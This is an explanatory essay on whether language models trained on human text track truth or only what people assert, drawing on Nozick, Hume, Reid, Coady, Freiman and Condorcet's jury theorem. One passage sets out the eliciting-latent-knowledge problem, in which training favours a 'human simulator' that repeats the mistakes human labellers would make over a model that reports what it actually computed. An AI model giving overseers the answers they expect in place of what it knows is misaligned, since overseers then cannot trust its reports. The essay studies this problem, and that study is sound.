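# Can a system trained on human testimony come to track truth instead of assertion?

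## What is the difference between tracking truth and tracking assertion?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models. Nearly all the information they can give users about history, medicine or tax law comes from documents that people wrote, and people write down mistakes, rumours and lies as well as facts. Philosophers use the word *testimony* for statements by which people tell others that something is so. Developers train a model on a body of text, called its *corpus*, that is full of testimony, good and bad.

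A system trained on human testimony tracks truth if its answers depend on how things are, and tracks assertion if they depend only on what people say. A system that tracks assertion will repeat people's errors as readily as their discoveries. The difference is easy to overlook because the usual answer to most questions is right, so both kinds of system give it. Their answers differ only where people are wrong, which is also where an independent source of answers would be most useful.

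### How a language model is made

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including the training data. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most of the text came from crawled sources such as web pages, and the developers added a large collection of academic papers. A shorter stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, computer code and question answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the commercial frontier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists similar sources: public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that a program generated.

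During pretraining, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token the author wrote. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in the corpus is labeled true or false.

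Suppose 100 authors in a corpus begin a sentence on a disputed matter the same way, and 80 finish it with a falsehood and 20 with the truth. A model that gives the falsehood a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the truth 0.99 and the falsehood 0.01 has an average penalty of 3.69, more than seven times as much. Training therefore pushes the model to match how often authors write each ending, and it would do so just as strongly if the 80 were right and the 20 wrong.

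Real passages come with context, which a good predictor uses. The same sentence may end one way in a medical textbook and another way on a fan forum. Most authors also get most ordinary facts right, so a program that has the facts right will often predict their writing better. For reasons like these, *Truthful AI* (2021) described language modelling as producing systems that are "somewhat" truthful by default, but doubted that it would produce truthful ones without further changes.

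A model may reproduce the errors and half-truths in its corpus, but it can also produce false statements that it did not copy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the corpus were true. One reason is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. A model that invents a birthday is tracking neither truth nor assertion, since nobody asserted that date.

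The picture is more mixed for post-training, the stage after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained their main Olmo 3 model on worked examples, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and, where the task allows it, a program checks the result. Worked examples teach the model to imitate, and paired answers teach it to produce what the person or program comparing them prefers. But a program that checks sums or computer code can reject an answer that every human reader would have accepted. The claim that a language model can only repeat what it has read is therefore much truer of pretraining than of the finished model. Kalai and colleagues also report that post-training reduces some inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

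### Where fact and statement part company

Suppose a claim is either true or false, and either most people who write about it call it true or most call it false. A perfect truth-tracker and a perfect reporter of *consensus*, the answer most sources would give, reply as follows.

| | People say it is true | People say it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It is true** | Both answer "true" | Truth-tracker: "true"; consensus reporter: "false" |
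| **It is false** | Truth-tracker: "false"; consensus reporter: "true" | Both answer "false" |

A system that tracks truth and one that tracks assertion give the same answers when people are right, so only questions that people get wrong can distinguish them. Bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, for instance, but in 1980 medical textbooks blamed stress and excess acid, and few doctors would have agreed that bacteria were responsible. A model trained on the medical writing of 1980 could have shown that it tracked truth instead of assertion on that question, but on few others in the same textbook. Researchers have since collected questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the 817 in *TruthfulQA* (2021).

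An ordinary test contains few questions on which the common answer is wrong. If the common answer is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, a system that always reports it scores 95% but gets the other 50 wrong. Suppose a second system works from the facts and is right 92% of the time, whatever people say. It gets 874 of the 950 right and 46 of the 50, for a total of 920. The first system is more accurate on this test by three percentage points. Only the scores on the 50 questions, 0 against 46, show that the second system does more than repeat the common answer.

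It is worse if the people who wrote the answer key share the common errors, because they will mark the consensus reporter right 1,000 times out of 1,000 and mark down the other system for its 46 discoveries. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a thought experiment about a model that must answer questions about a room under camera surveillance. A "direct translator" puts into words what the model has itself computed about the room. A "human simulator" computes what a person watching the same footage would conclude. Wherever people judge the footage correctly, the two give identical answers, so training cannot favour either. If the human labels contain a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

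### Nozick's two conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from a book of 1981, asked what a person needs, besides a belief that happens to be true, in order to know something. He proposed two conditions:

1. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
2. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

A true belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth". Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, give Nozick's names for the conditions, variation and adherence, and find earlier versions of the idea in work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman. Both conditions concern only some imaginable situations. To test the first, we take the situations where the claim is false, consider those most like the actual one, and ask what the person would believe there.

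The second condition can fail even when a claim is true and a person believes it. Nozick showed this with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed, and the newspapers print the story in their first edition. Later all the country's media falsely deny it, and everyone who encounters the denial either accepts it or no longer knows what to think. One person misses the denials and still correctly believes that the dictator is dead. The first condition holds, because this person would not have believed the story if the dictator had lived. The second fails, because the person kept the belief only by happening to miss the denials. A language model whose corpus ended with the first edition would be in the same position, since its answer would be right but would have been wrong if the corpus had been gathered a day later.

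Applying the conditions to a model requires deciding what counts as belief and what to hold fixed. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, suggest that a model believes a claim when it assigns the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. That definition is enough here and requires no view about whether models have minds. *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) states the conditions with the method of forming the belief held fixed. For a model, the natural choice of method is the whole process of gathering a corpus and training on it. Holding the finished corpus fixed would make the test trivial, because no change in the world could then alter the model.

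A model trained on human text meets both of Nozick's conditions for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If Australia had chosen Melbourne instead, maps, newspapers and schoolbooks would name Melbourne as the capital, and so would the model's answers. The first condition fails for the 1980 textbook account of what causes ulcers. The textbooks would have read the same whether or not bacteria caused ulcers, and so would the answers of a model trained on them.

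A system that only reports consensus can also meet the two conditions on Canberra, because the consensus there follows the facts. To track truth in the full sense, a system must change its answers when the facts change and still answer correctly when people's statements are wrong.

The best-known objection to Nozick's account, as Becker and Black report, is that a person can meet the conditions for one claim and fail them for another that obviously follows from it, although knowledge ought to carry over. This is a serious problem for a definition of knowledge, but less serious for a test of whether a system's answers change with the facts. Mathematics poses a more important difficulty for such a test. Because 17 × 24 could not have been anything other than 408, there is no situation in which to try out the first condition, and the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush concluded that knowledge of logical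 truths needs separate treatment. In practice, one can vary the question instead of the world by asking for products that nobody has ever printed.

### How a fact reaches an answer

In the Canberra case, the model tracked the fact indirectly. The fact influenced what legislators, mapmakers and many others wrote, and their writing influenced the model's answer. In direct contact, a measurement, an observation or a test result would bear on the answer itself. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) draws a similar distinction between inherited and live "answerability", using the example sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence may be true whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model working from text alone. With the instrument, a sample with a different lead content would have produced a different figure, whereas the model may give this figure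 because similar ones are common in laboratory reports.

Indirect tracking is still valuable, since people learn most of what they know about the world this way. But it is only as reliable as the connection between the facts and the writing. Reynolds's counterexample is propaganda, which can influence a model as lastingly as a body of careful measurements does, even though its writers answered to a party and their audience. If a fact changes after training ends, the model's answers cannot reflect the change unless someone gives it new information.

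### Bayes' rule and calibration

How strongly a statement supports the thing stated is a matter of degree, and Bayes' rule measures it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before × (probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if the claim is false)

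Suppose a claim has a 20% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, before a witness asserts it. The witness would assert it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so the *likelihood ratio* is 90/10, or 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 4, so the claim's *posterior*, its probability after the evidence, is 9/13, or about 69%.

Nozick's first condition requires the likelihood ratio to have a small denominator, and his second requires a large numerator. If people would assert the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and their assertion leaves the odds unchanged. The 950 easy questions are uninformative for the same reason, since a truth-tracker and a consensus reporter of equal skill are equally likely to answer them correctly.

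Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 70 of the 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, and if forecasts at other percentages match the outcomes as closely. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in language models by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

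In more than 650 such experiments, nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models became overconfident after post-training. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics problems. Kalai and colleagues reprint a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

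Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the pretraining penalty. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, lowering its confidence would reduce the penalty, and training tends to find such simple improvements. But in this argument, an answer is right if it matches how the text continues, so the model in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated about what authors write even though it gave 0.8 to the popular falsehood.

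A system can have a good record on questions of fact and still track assertion instead of truth, because calibration depends on the questions used to measure it. Suppose the perfect reporter of consensus gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, and 950 are right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but it is also 95% confident on the 50 questions where people are wrong, and it gets all of those wrong.

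## When is it reasonable to believe what one is told?

Most people know their date of birth only from a parent and a birth certificate, and they learned most of what they know about history or medicine from other people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes this as a far-reaching dependence on testimony. Philosophers accept that we depend on testimony but disagree about what makes it reasonable to do so. Their answers are relevant to language models in two ways, because a model takes in testimony during training and produces something very like testimony when it answers a question.

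### Experience or entitlement

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust testimony because experience has shown it to be reliable, not because anything in a report itself connects it to the event it describes. Reports usually match the facts because people tend to remember what they saw, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Our trust should therefore depend on how reliable such reports have been. Hume wrote that a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other justify only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong one. He also thought it sensible to be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, hesitate or insist too forcefully. He most famously used this principle to argue against reports of miracles.

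Philosophers now call this position reductionism. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) defines it by two requirements. The hearer must have positive reasons from outside testimony, such as perception or memory, to think the speaker is reliable, and must have no evidence that the statement is false or improbable.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in work collected as *The Philosophy of Reid*, pointed out that children believe what people tell them long before they have any track record to consult. He also saw a difficulty in appealing to experience, since it shows how people have used words in the past, but they are free to use them differently tomorrow. A promise to be honest would not help, since we would have to trust the promise. Reid concluded that human nature contains two matching principles. The principle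 of veracity is a tendency to say what one thinks, so strong that even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say, which is unlimited in children until they meet with deceit and remains strong through life.

Modern followers of Reid hold that a hearer is entitled to believe a statement unless there is reason to doubt it. This fits how people behave when they are lost in a strange city and follow the directions of the first stranger they meet.

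The best-known modern argument against Hume comes from C. A. J. Coady's book *Testimony* (1992). Coady asked whose experience is supposed to supply the record. If it is mankind's, each of us knows about it only from what others have told us, so Hume's argument is circular. If it is the hearer's own, the record is far too small. A traveller may have confirmed that Paris exists, but not that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 or that the liver makes bile, and hardly anybody has checked a fair sample of all these kinds of report against the facts. *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a review published by Metanexus, gives Coady's conclusion that any justification for relying on testimony must itself depend on testimony.

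Hume may have a better defence than Coady allowed. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that critics have misunderstood what Hume wanted hearers to observe. On this reading, we learn from dealing with other people what they are like, including that they care about truth and dislike being found out. This knowledge of human nature supports trust even in reports we could never check, so a hearer need not match reports with facts subject by subject.

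### Judging the speaker or the statement

Elizabeth Fricker argues that even if nobody can show that testimony in general is reliable, a hearer can watch for signs that a particular speaker is insincere or does not know the subject. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she requires hearers to do this, though not necessarily consciously. They must be disposed to notice such signs and to withhold belief when they appear.

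In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey questions the common assumption that a hearer learns by taking on something the speaker knows. She imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately, because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils come to know that modern humans evolved from an earlier species, although the teacher doesn't know this herself because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of the statement matters rather than the speaker's belief, though the hearer also needs some reason of their own to trust the statement. In Nozick's terms, the teacher's statements track the truth even though her beliefs don't. If the evidence had pointed elsewhere, she would have taught something else, but her beliefs would have stayed the same.

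### The model as a hearer

During pretraining, a language model is like one of Reid's children who never meets with deceit, because nothing marks a passage as false. Fricker's monitoring requires a hearer both to detect unreliable speakers and to withhold belief from them. Pretraining encourages detection, since signs that an author is selling something, or has no medical training, help to predict what the author will write next. But it rewards the model for predicting the sales pitch or the bad advice correctly, not for discounting it. A pretrained model may therefore contain much of the information that a careful hearer would use to judge a speaker, without using it to decide what is true.

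Other stages of development come closer to monitoring. Developers do some of it for the model when they choose which documents go into the corpus, but only as well as they can recognise a bad source. Human ratings in post-training have the same weakness, because raters judge an answer by what they already believe, and they learned most of that from testimony. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't rely on testimony, but it tests answers rather than the reliability of sources, so a model can learn from it to multiply correctly without learning which historians to trust.

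A trained model that searches the web could monitor its sources one at a time, much as a person does. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, evaluations of such systems still mostly test whether claims match the retrieved text and whether citations are correct. A model could pass these tests by accurately reporting and citing an unreliable page. Marchal and colleagues want developers to reward models for assessing the knowledge and trustworthiness of the other agents they deal with.

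Coady's objection is a problem for people and a much bigger one for a language model. People have checked only a little of what they have heard, but they check some of it every day, such as whether there is milk in the fridge or whether the bus comes at ten past. If Faulkner is right about Hume, a hearer can learn enough from such small checks to know what other people are like. Pretraining on text includes no such checks. The model learns about human honesty only from what people have written about it, and as Reid remarked, nobody with common sense takes a man's own word for his honesty.

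A learner that has only text can compare statements about what causes ulcers, or who won a battle, only with other statements. A reader can check some parts of a corpus, such as worked calculations and computer code, without trusting anyone. Developers also train many models on images and video, which can provide evidence other than statements.

Reid's case for a child's entitlement to believe what it is told may not extend to a model. Reid thought credulity reasonable because it is matched to speakers who tell the truth by natural impulse. A modern corpus also includes advertisements, propaganda, novels and synthetic text from programs that have no such impulse, so the trust that serves a child well among family and neighbours could serve a model badly on the open web.

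### Checking testimony against testimony

The best reply on the model's behalf is that one can learn a great deal by comparing statements. Suppose a local history says that a bridge opened in 1890, but a newspaper reported an accident on it in 1885, a letter writer complained about the cost of its piers in 1883, and an 1886 timetable lists trains that cross it. The local history is almost certainly wrong, and a reader can discover this from the documents alone. Historians routinely work this way, and a corpus holds far more material for such comparisons than any historian could read.

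The comparison proves only that at least one of the documents is wrong. To conclude that the error is in the local history, the reader must assume that the newspaper, the letter and the timetable were not copied from each other and do not share a source of error. That assumption is safe for a Victorian bridge, but it is a further claim about the sources, and a learner with only text has to get it from text as well.

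Such comparisons also cannot show that a corpus is right where its documents agree. A reader in 1980 who doubted the textbook account of ulcers could have compared it with lecture notes, review articles and leaflets for patients, and would have found the same explanation, stress and acid, in nearly all of them.

Coady had a second argument that might seem to fill this gap. As *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* explains, it draws on the philosophers Donald Davidson and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and holds that people could not communicate unless many of their beliefs were true. If English speakers applied the word "red" at random, no child could learn what it meant, and neither could a model. On this view, any corpus from which a model can learn a language must contain a lot of truth. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* takes Hume's side. But even if Coady is right, the argument guarantees only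 that people are right about many things, most of them probably ordinary. It does not rule out shared errors that leave communication intact, such as doctors' belief that stress caused ulcers.

### The model as a speaker

When a model answers a question, its user becomes the hearer. Lackey's teacher shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what they say. Freiman (2024) notes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey still reserves testimony for persons, which excludes models, on the grounds that only persons have intentions, desires and goals of the relevant kinds. Freiman finds three requirements behind the usual view. A testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone the hearer can trust, which is more than relying on them.

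Freiman accepts that a chatbot meets none of these requirements and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge from a chatbot by AI-testimony if:

1. the output states a claim, or the person can infer one from it;
2. an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
3. the person experiences the output much as they would experience a human telling them the same thing;
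4. the claim is true.

Freiman does not count a recorded station announcement as AI testimony, because no AI generated it. When a phone reads out a text message from someone's brother, the testimony is the brother's. But Freiman does count the answers of Helen, a virtual assistant that drew on World Health Organization data and could report how many Covid-19 vaccine doses had been given worldwide.

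Helen's answer would have been different if the data had been different. A language model working from memory might give a figure from an old article or make one up. Freiman's conditions do not distinguish these cases, as long as the figure is true. Taken literally, they even count a lucky guess as knowledge, since a model that invents a birthday and happens to get the date right satisfies all four. The conditions describe where an output comes from and how it seems to the listener, who needs some other way to decide whether to believe it.

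*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) rejects treating a model's answers as the joint testimony of everyone who wrote the corpus, because those writers did not intend to tell the user anything and because this view hides the responsibility of the people who built the system. The view also fits poorly with the fact that the writers often disagree and that models sometimes make claims none of them made.

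### The model as an instrument

A model might also be an instrument, like a thermometer or a fuel gauge. A driver can learn from the gauge that the tank is half full because the amount of fuel causes the needle's position. Freiman also reports the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that we rely on instruments by induction, so the more often the readings prove right, the better the reason to accept the next one. This is close to Hume's account of witnesses, and it doesn't require the gauge to have intentions.

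Freiman objects that these theories deal with signs such as needles and lights, whereas a chatbot produces sentences, whose content we need to assess. But we can assess what a sentence says and still regard its source as an instrument. A stronger objection is that a thermometer responds directly to the room's temperature, while a text-trained model responds to most facts only through what people have written.

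A model is also harder to check than a thermometer. If a thermometer is accurate at the freezing and boiling points of water, we have good reason to trust it in between. Questions about capital cities and drug doses don't lie on a comparable scale, so a model's accuracy on capitals is weak evidence of its accuracy on doses.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output does not, by itself, give anyone a reason to believe anything. They begin with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim is an action, one that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire has not really made that claim, because the child has no idea that it is a reason to grab a favourite toy and run.

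If assertion is an action, other people can hold the speaker responsible for it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because it makes no sense to speak of a machine feeling remorse or being punished. They trace this to machines' lack of expressive faces and bodies. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support the argument equally well. It follows that machines do not assert anything, and that their output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it.

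The weak point in this argument is the step from "this is not an assertion" to "this is not evidence". Brandom also discusses a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot makes no claim, but Brandom allows that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is in view, because the two reliably go together. If the parrot squawks at 95% of red things and 5% of other things, then by Bayes' rule a squawk multiplies the odds that the thing is red by 19. A sworn statement from a human witness with the same error rates would multiply the odds by the same factor.

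Sparrow and Flenady would answer that the person who has studied the parrot draws the inference and takes responsibility for it. That is true, but the person could infer nothing from the squawk unless it was already evidence. They also accept a view close to Hume's, that a person with a record of sound judgement may not need a complete explanation of how a machine works if they have observed its reliability over time.

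The argument is more persuasive when applied to the people who use machines. A doctor may have to answer for a diagnosis that came from a system whose workings nobody in the hospital can check. Answering "the machine said so" might excuse the doctor, but it would not justify the diagnosis.

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that people who assert something in public stake some of their reputation on it. Others can track how often they are right, and can ask what they meant and how they know. The essay argues that generated text has nobody behind it who can stake a reputation or answer such questions, and that people should not publish it as if somebody had written it. In the comments, one reader objected that models already investigate by running code and correcting their own work.

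The essay also raises a problem that does affect reliability. Suppose David thinks badly of Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find this out by asking them. A model's answer may combine what many writers said without naming any of them, so its reader can't find out whether they all relied on the same person.

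Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that readers can easily verify is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The other gives first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have written both, readers could still check the number, so it would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless because their value as evidence depended on the speakers having been there.

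### What depends on the answer

Whether a model's output counts as testimony matters most for responsibility. On the assurance view, which Álvarez and Espinosa describe, we are justified in believing a speaker partly because the speaker has personally guaranteed that the statement is true. If the speaker breaks that guarantee, we have a right to complain. We may blame a doctor who misses a common disease, and perhaps sue, but we don't feel betrayed by a faulty speedometer. If a model's answers are not testimony, any complaint by a user harmed by a false one is against the people who built the model, sold it or passed on its output, not against the model itself.

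*Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) describes an expert declaration that the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock wrote, with help from a language model, in defence of a Minnesota law. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and misattributed a third. The court excluded it and reminded the state's lawyers that they were personally responsible for the accuracy of everything they filed and could not delegate that duty.

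The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose work Álvarez and Espinosa discuss, argue that a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They think a language model could meet the first two conditions but not the third, because nothing is bad for it. That is a good reason not to blame a model, but it does not show that its answers are unreliable. If developers retrain a model when users find mistakes, its answers can improve even if the model has nothing to lose.

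A speaker's standing is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors without getting an accurate diagnosis. His mother then entered his medical records into ChatGPT, which identified the condition. Unlike the chatbot, the doctors were capable of testimony and answerable for their mistakes. One success does not show how often ChatGPT's diagnoses are correct, but we could find out by comparing many of them with test results, without first deciding whether they are testimony. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that a system needs neither understanding nor intentions for its outputs to be justified, provided they reliably track the truth.

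When people are responsible for what they say, however, that is some evidence that they are reliable. Hume's witnesses tell the truth partly because they fear exposure, and Marchal and colleagues point out that peer review and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of experts. A model's answer lacks this support unless a person vouches for it, so its users depend more on a record of how often such answers have been right. Coady's objection applies to compiling that record too, because the people who mark the answers learned most of what they know from testimony.

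## When does agreement among many sources show that a claim is true?

A hearer who cannot check a claim can count the sources that make it, but their agreement supports the claim only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if it were false. Twelve strangers at different windows would be very unlikely to report the same fire if there were none, so there is almost certainly a fire. When twelve websites print the same quotation from Einstein, their agreement may be much weaker evidence, because eleven of them may have copied it from the twelfth, which may have invented it.

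### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. He considered a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states his two assumptions:

1. Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
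2. Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each source is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and about 98% in a group of 101. The last figure is so high because on average about 61 of the 101 sources are right, and the number seldom falls as low as 50. If each source is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 sources for the majority to be right about 98% of the time.

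Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if each source is right less than half the time, adding sources makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 101 independent sources is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Even well-informed people can be wrong more often than right on a particular question. Doctors in 1980 were right about most diseases, but most were wrong about the cause of stomach ulcers, so polling more of them would have made a wrong majority more likely.

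### Hume's problem of miracles

Hume held that testimony could establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. We can use Bayes' rule to make this comparison numerically. Suppose an extraordinary event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and each witness reports it 99% of the time if it happened and 1% of the time if it did not. Each independent witness who reports the event then multiplies the odds that it happened by 99.

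| Witnesses | Odds if they are independent | Probability if they are independent | Probability if the others copied the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 9,999 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 9,801 to 9,999 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 9,999 | 99% | 1% |

We can see why the figure for one witness is so low by counting cases. Among a million claims of this kind, 100 are true, and the witness reports 99 of them. The other 999,900 are false, and the witness reports 1% of those too, making 9,999 false reports.

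A few good witnesses can establish something very improbable, but only if they are independent. Hume objected to reports of miracles partly because believers share a love of wonders and a religious motive, which is a reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

### Followers who add nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second believer adds anything to the first. Suppose an expert has asserted a claim and someone else then agrees. The agreement multiplies the odds by

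probability of agreeing with the expert if the claim is true ÷ probability of agreeing with the expert if the claim is false

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru's claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. If followers accept 80% of what the guru teaches, true or false, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1, and even a thousand such followers add no evidence. A second person's agreement adds weight only if that person has some chance of catching the expert's mistake, perhaps by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in the expert's reasons.

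David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote *Testimony*) replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general, since followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Jennifer Lackey made a similar argument, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer first, his agreement is additional evidence that it is correct. His agreement is also evidence if he checked only that Beth was good at logic, because an onlooker then has more reason to think her reliable. Lackey agrees that if he copied her blindly, his agreement adds no evidence.

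These replies are right about followers who use some judgement, and Goldman's ratio can account for such followers. An editor who reprints every true story but rejects a third of the false ones multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5. Ten editors who check in unrelated ways multiply the odds by about 58. But if all ten consult the same reference book, the last nine don't raise the odds further.

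In Barnett's example, nobody copies anyone else. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge by the way chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the chicken is about equally likely to be either. Anyone who knows what one of the millions thinks already knows what the rest think, so Barnett concludes that agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that we could not have predicted it.

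### Common causes

Sources can share errors without communicating. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but *Jury Theorems* lists several influences that remain, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room.

Suppose the available evidence is sound on 90% of questions, and each source is right 65% of the time on those. On the other 10%, the evidence is misleading, and each source is right only 15% of the time. Overall, each source is still right 60% of the time, as in the first example. But a majority of 101 sources is right on about 90% of questions instead of 98%, because it is wrong on nearly all the questions where the evidence is misleading. Adding more sources would not raise its accuracy above 90%.

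The example also shows what *Jury Theorems* calls a fundamental tension between Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence. The sources are independent only if we hold the state of the evidence fixed, but then they are not competent in cases where the evidence is misleading. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2016) credits Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann with showing in general that a very large group whose judgments have common causes can judge well but less than perfectly. Dietrich and Christian List had earlier shown that if everyone relies on a few fallible sources, the group can be no more reliable than those sources.

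### The effective number of sources

A correlation, *r*, measures how much two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If two sources are each wrong 40% of the time, both are wrong on 16% of questions when *r* is 0, and on only 18.4% when *r* is 0.1.

Such a small correlation hardly matters for two sources but matters a great deal for many. Let *p* be the probability that each of *n* sources is right. *Variance* measures how widely the share of right answers swings from one question to the next, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives it as

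*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent sources the second factor is 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With correlated sources it levels off at *p*(1 − *p*)*r*. Comparing the two cases gives the number of independent sources that would produce the same variance:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.1, ten sources are worth about five independent ones, 100 are worth about nine, and a million are worth just under ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

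The effective number of independent sources is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right, because that depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their average correlation. In the example of misleading evidence, the correlation between any two sources is about 0.09, so even an unlimited number are equivalent to about eleven independent ones. A majority of eleven independent sources would be right 75% of the time, but the majority in the example was right 90% of the time.

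*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that an error floor remains under a different pattern, in which each model's success depends on both shared and private luck. If *a* is each model's accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation that the shared luck produces in their underlying scores, the majority's error rate can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*)/√*ρ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time with *ρ* = 0.4, a majority vote can't reduce the error rate below about 9%.

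Pivato proves that, given some mild conditions on competence, a large group still converges on the truth if the average correlation between its members shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This can happen in a social network where nobody has too many connections, and it can happen even when members discuss the question, as long as no individual has too much influence. Suppose each of a million people has a correlation of 0.5 with ten friends and none with anyone else. The average correlation is then about 0.000005, and the million people provide about as much evidence as 167,000 independent sources. A weak influence on everybody reduces the group's reliability far more than a strong influence within small circles.

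### A corpus full of copies

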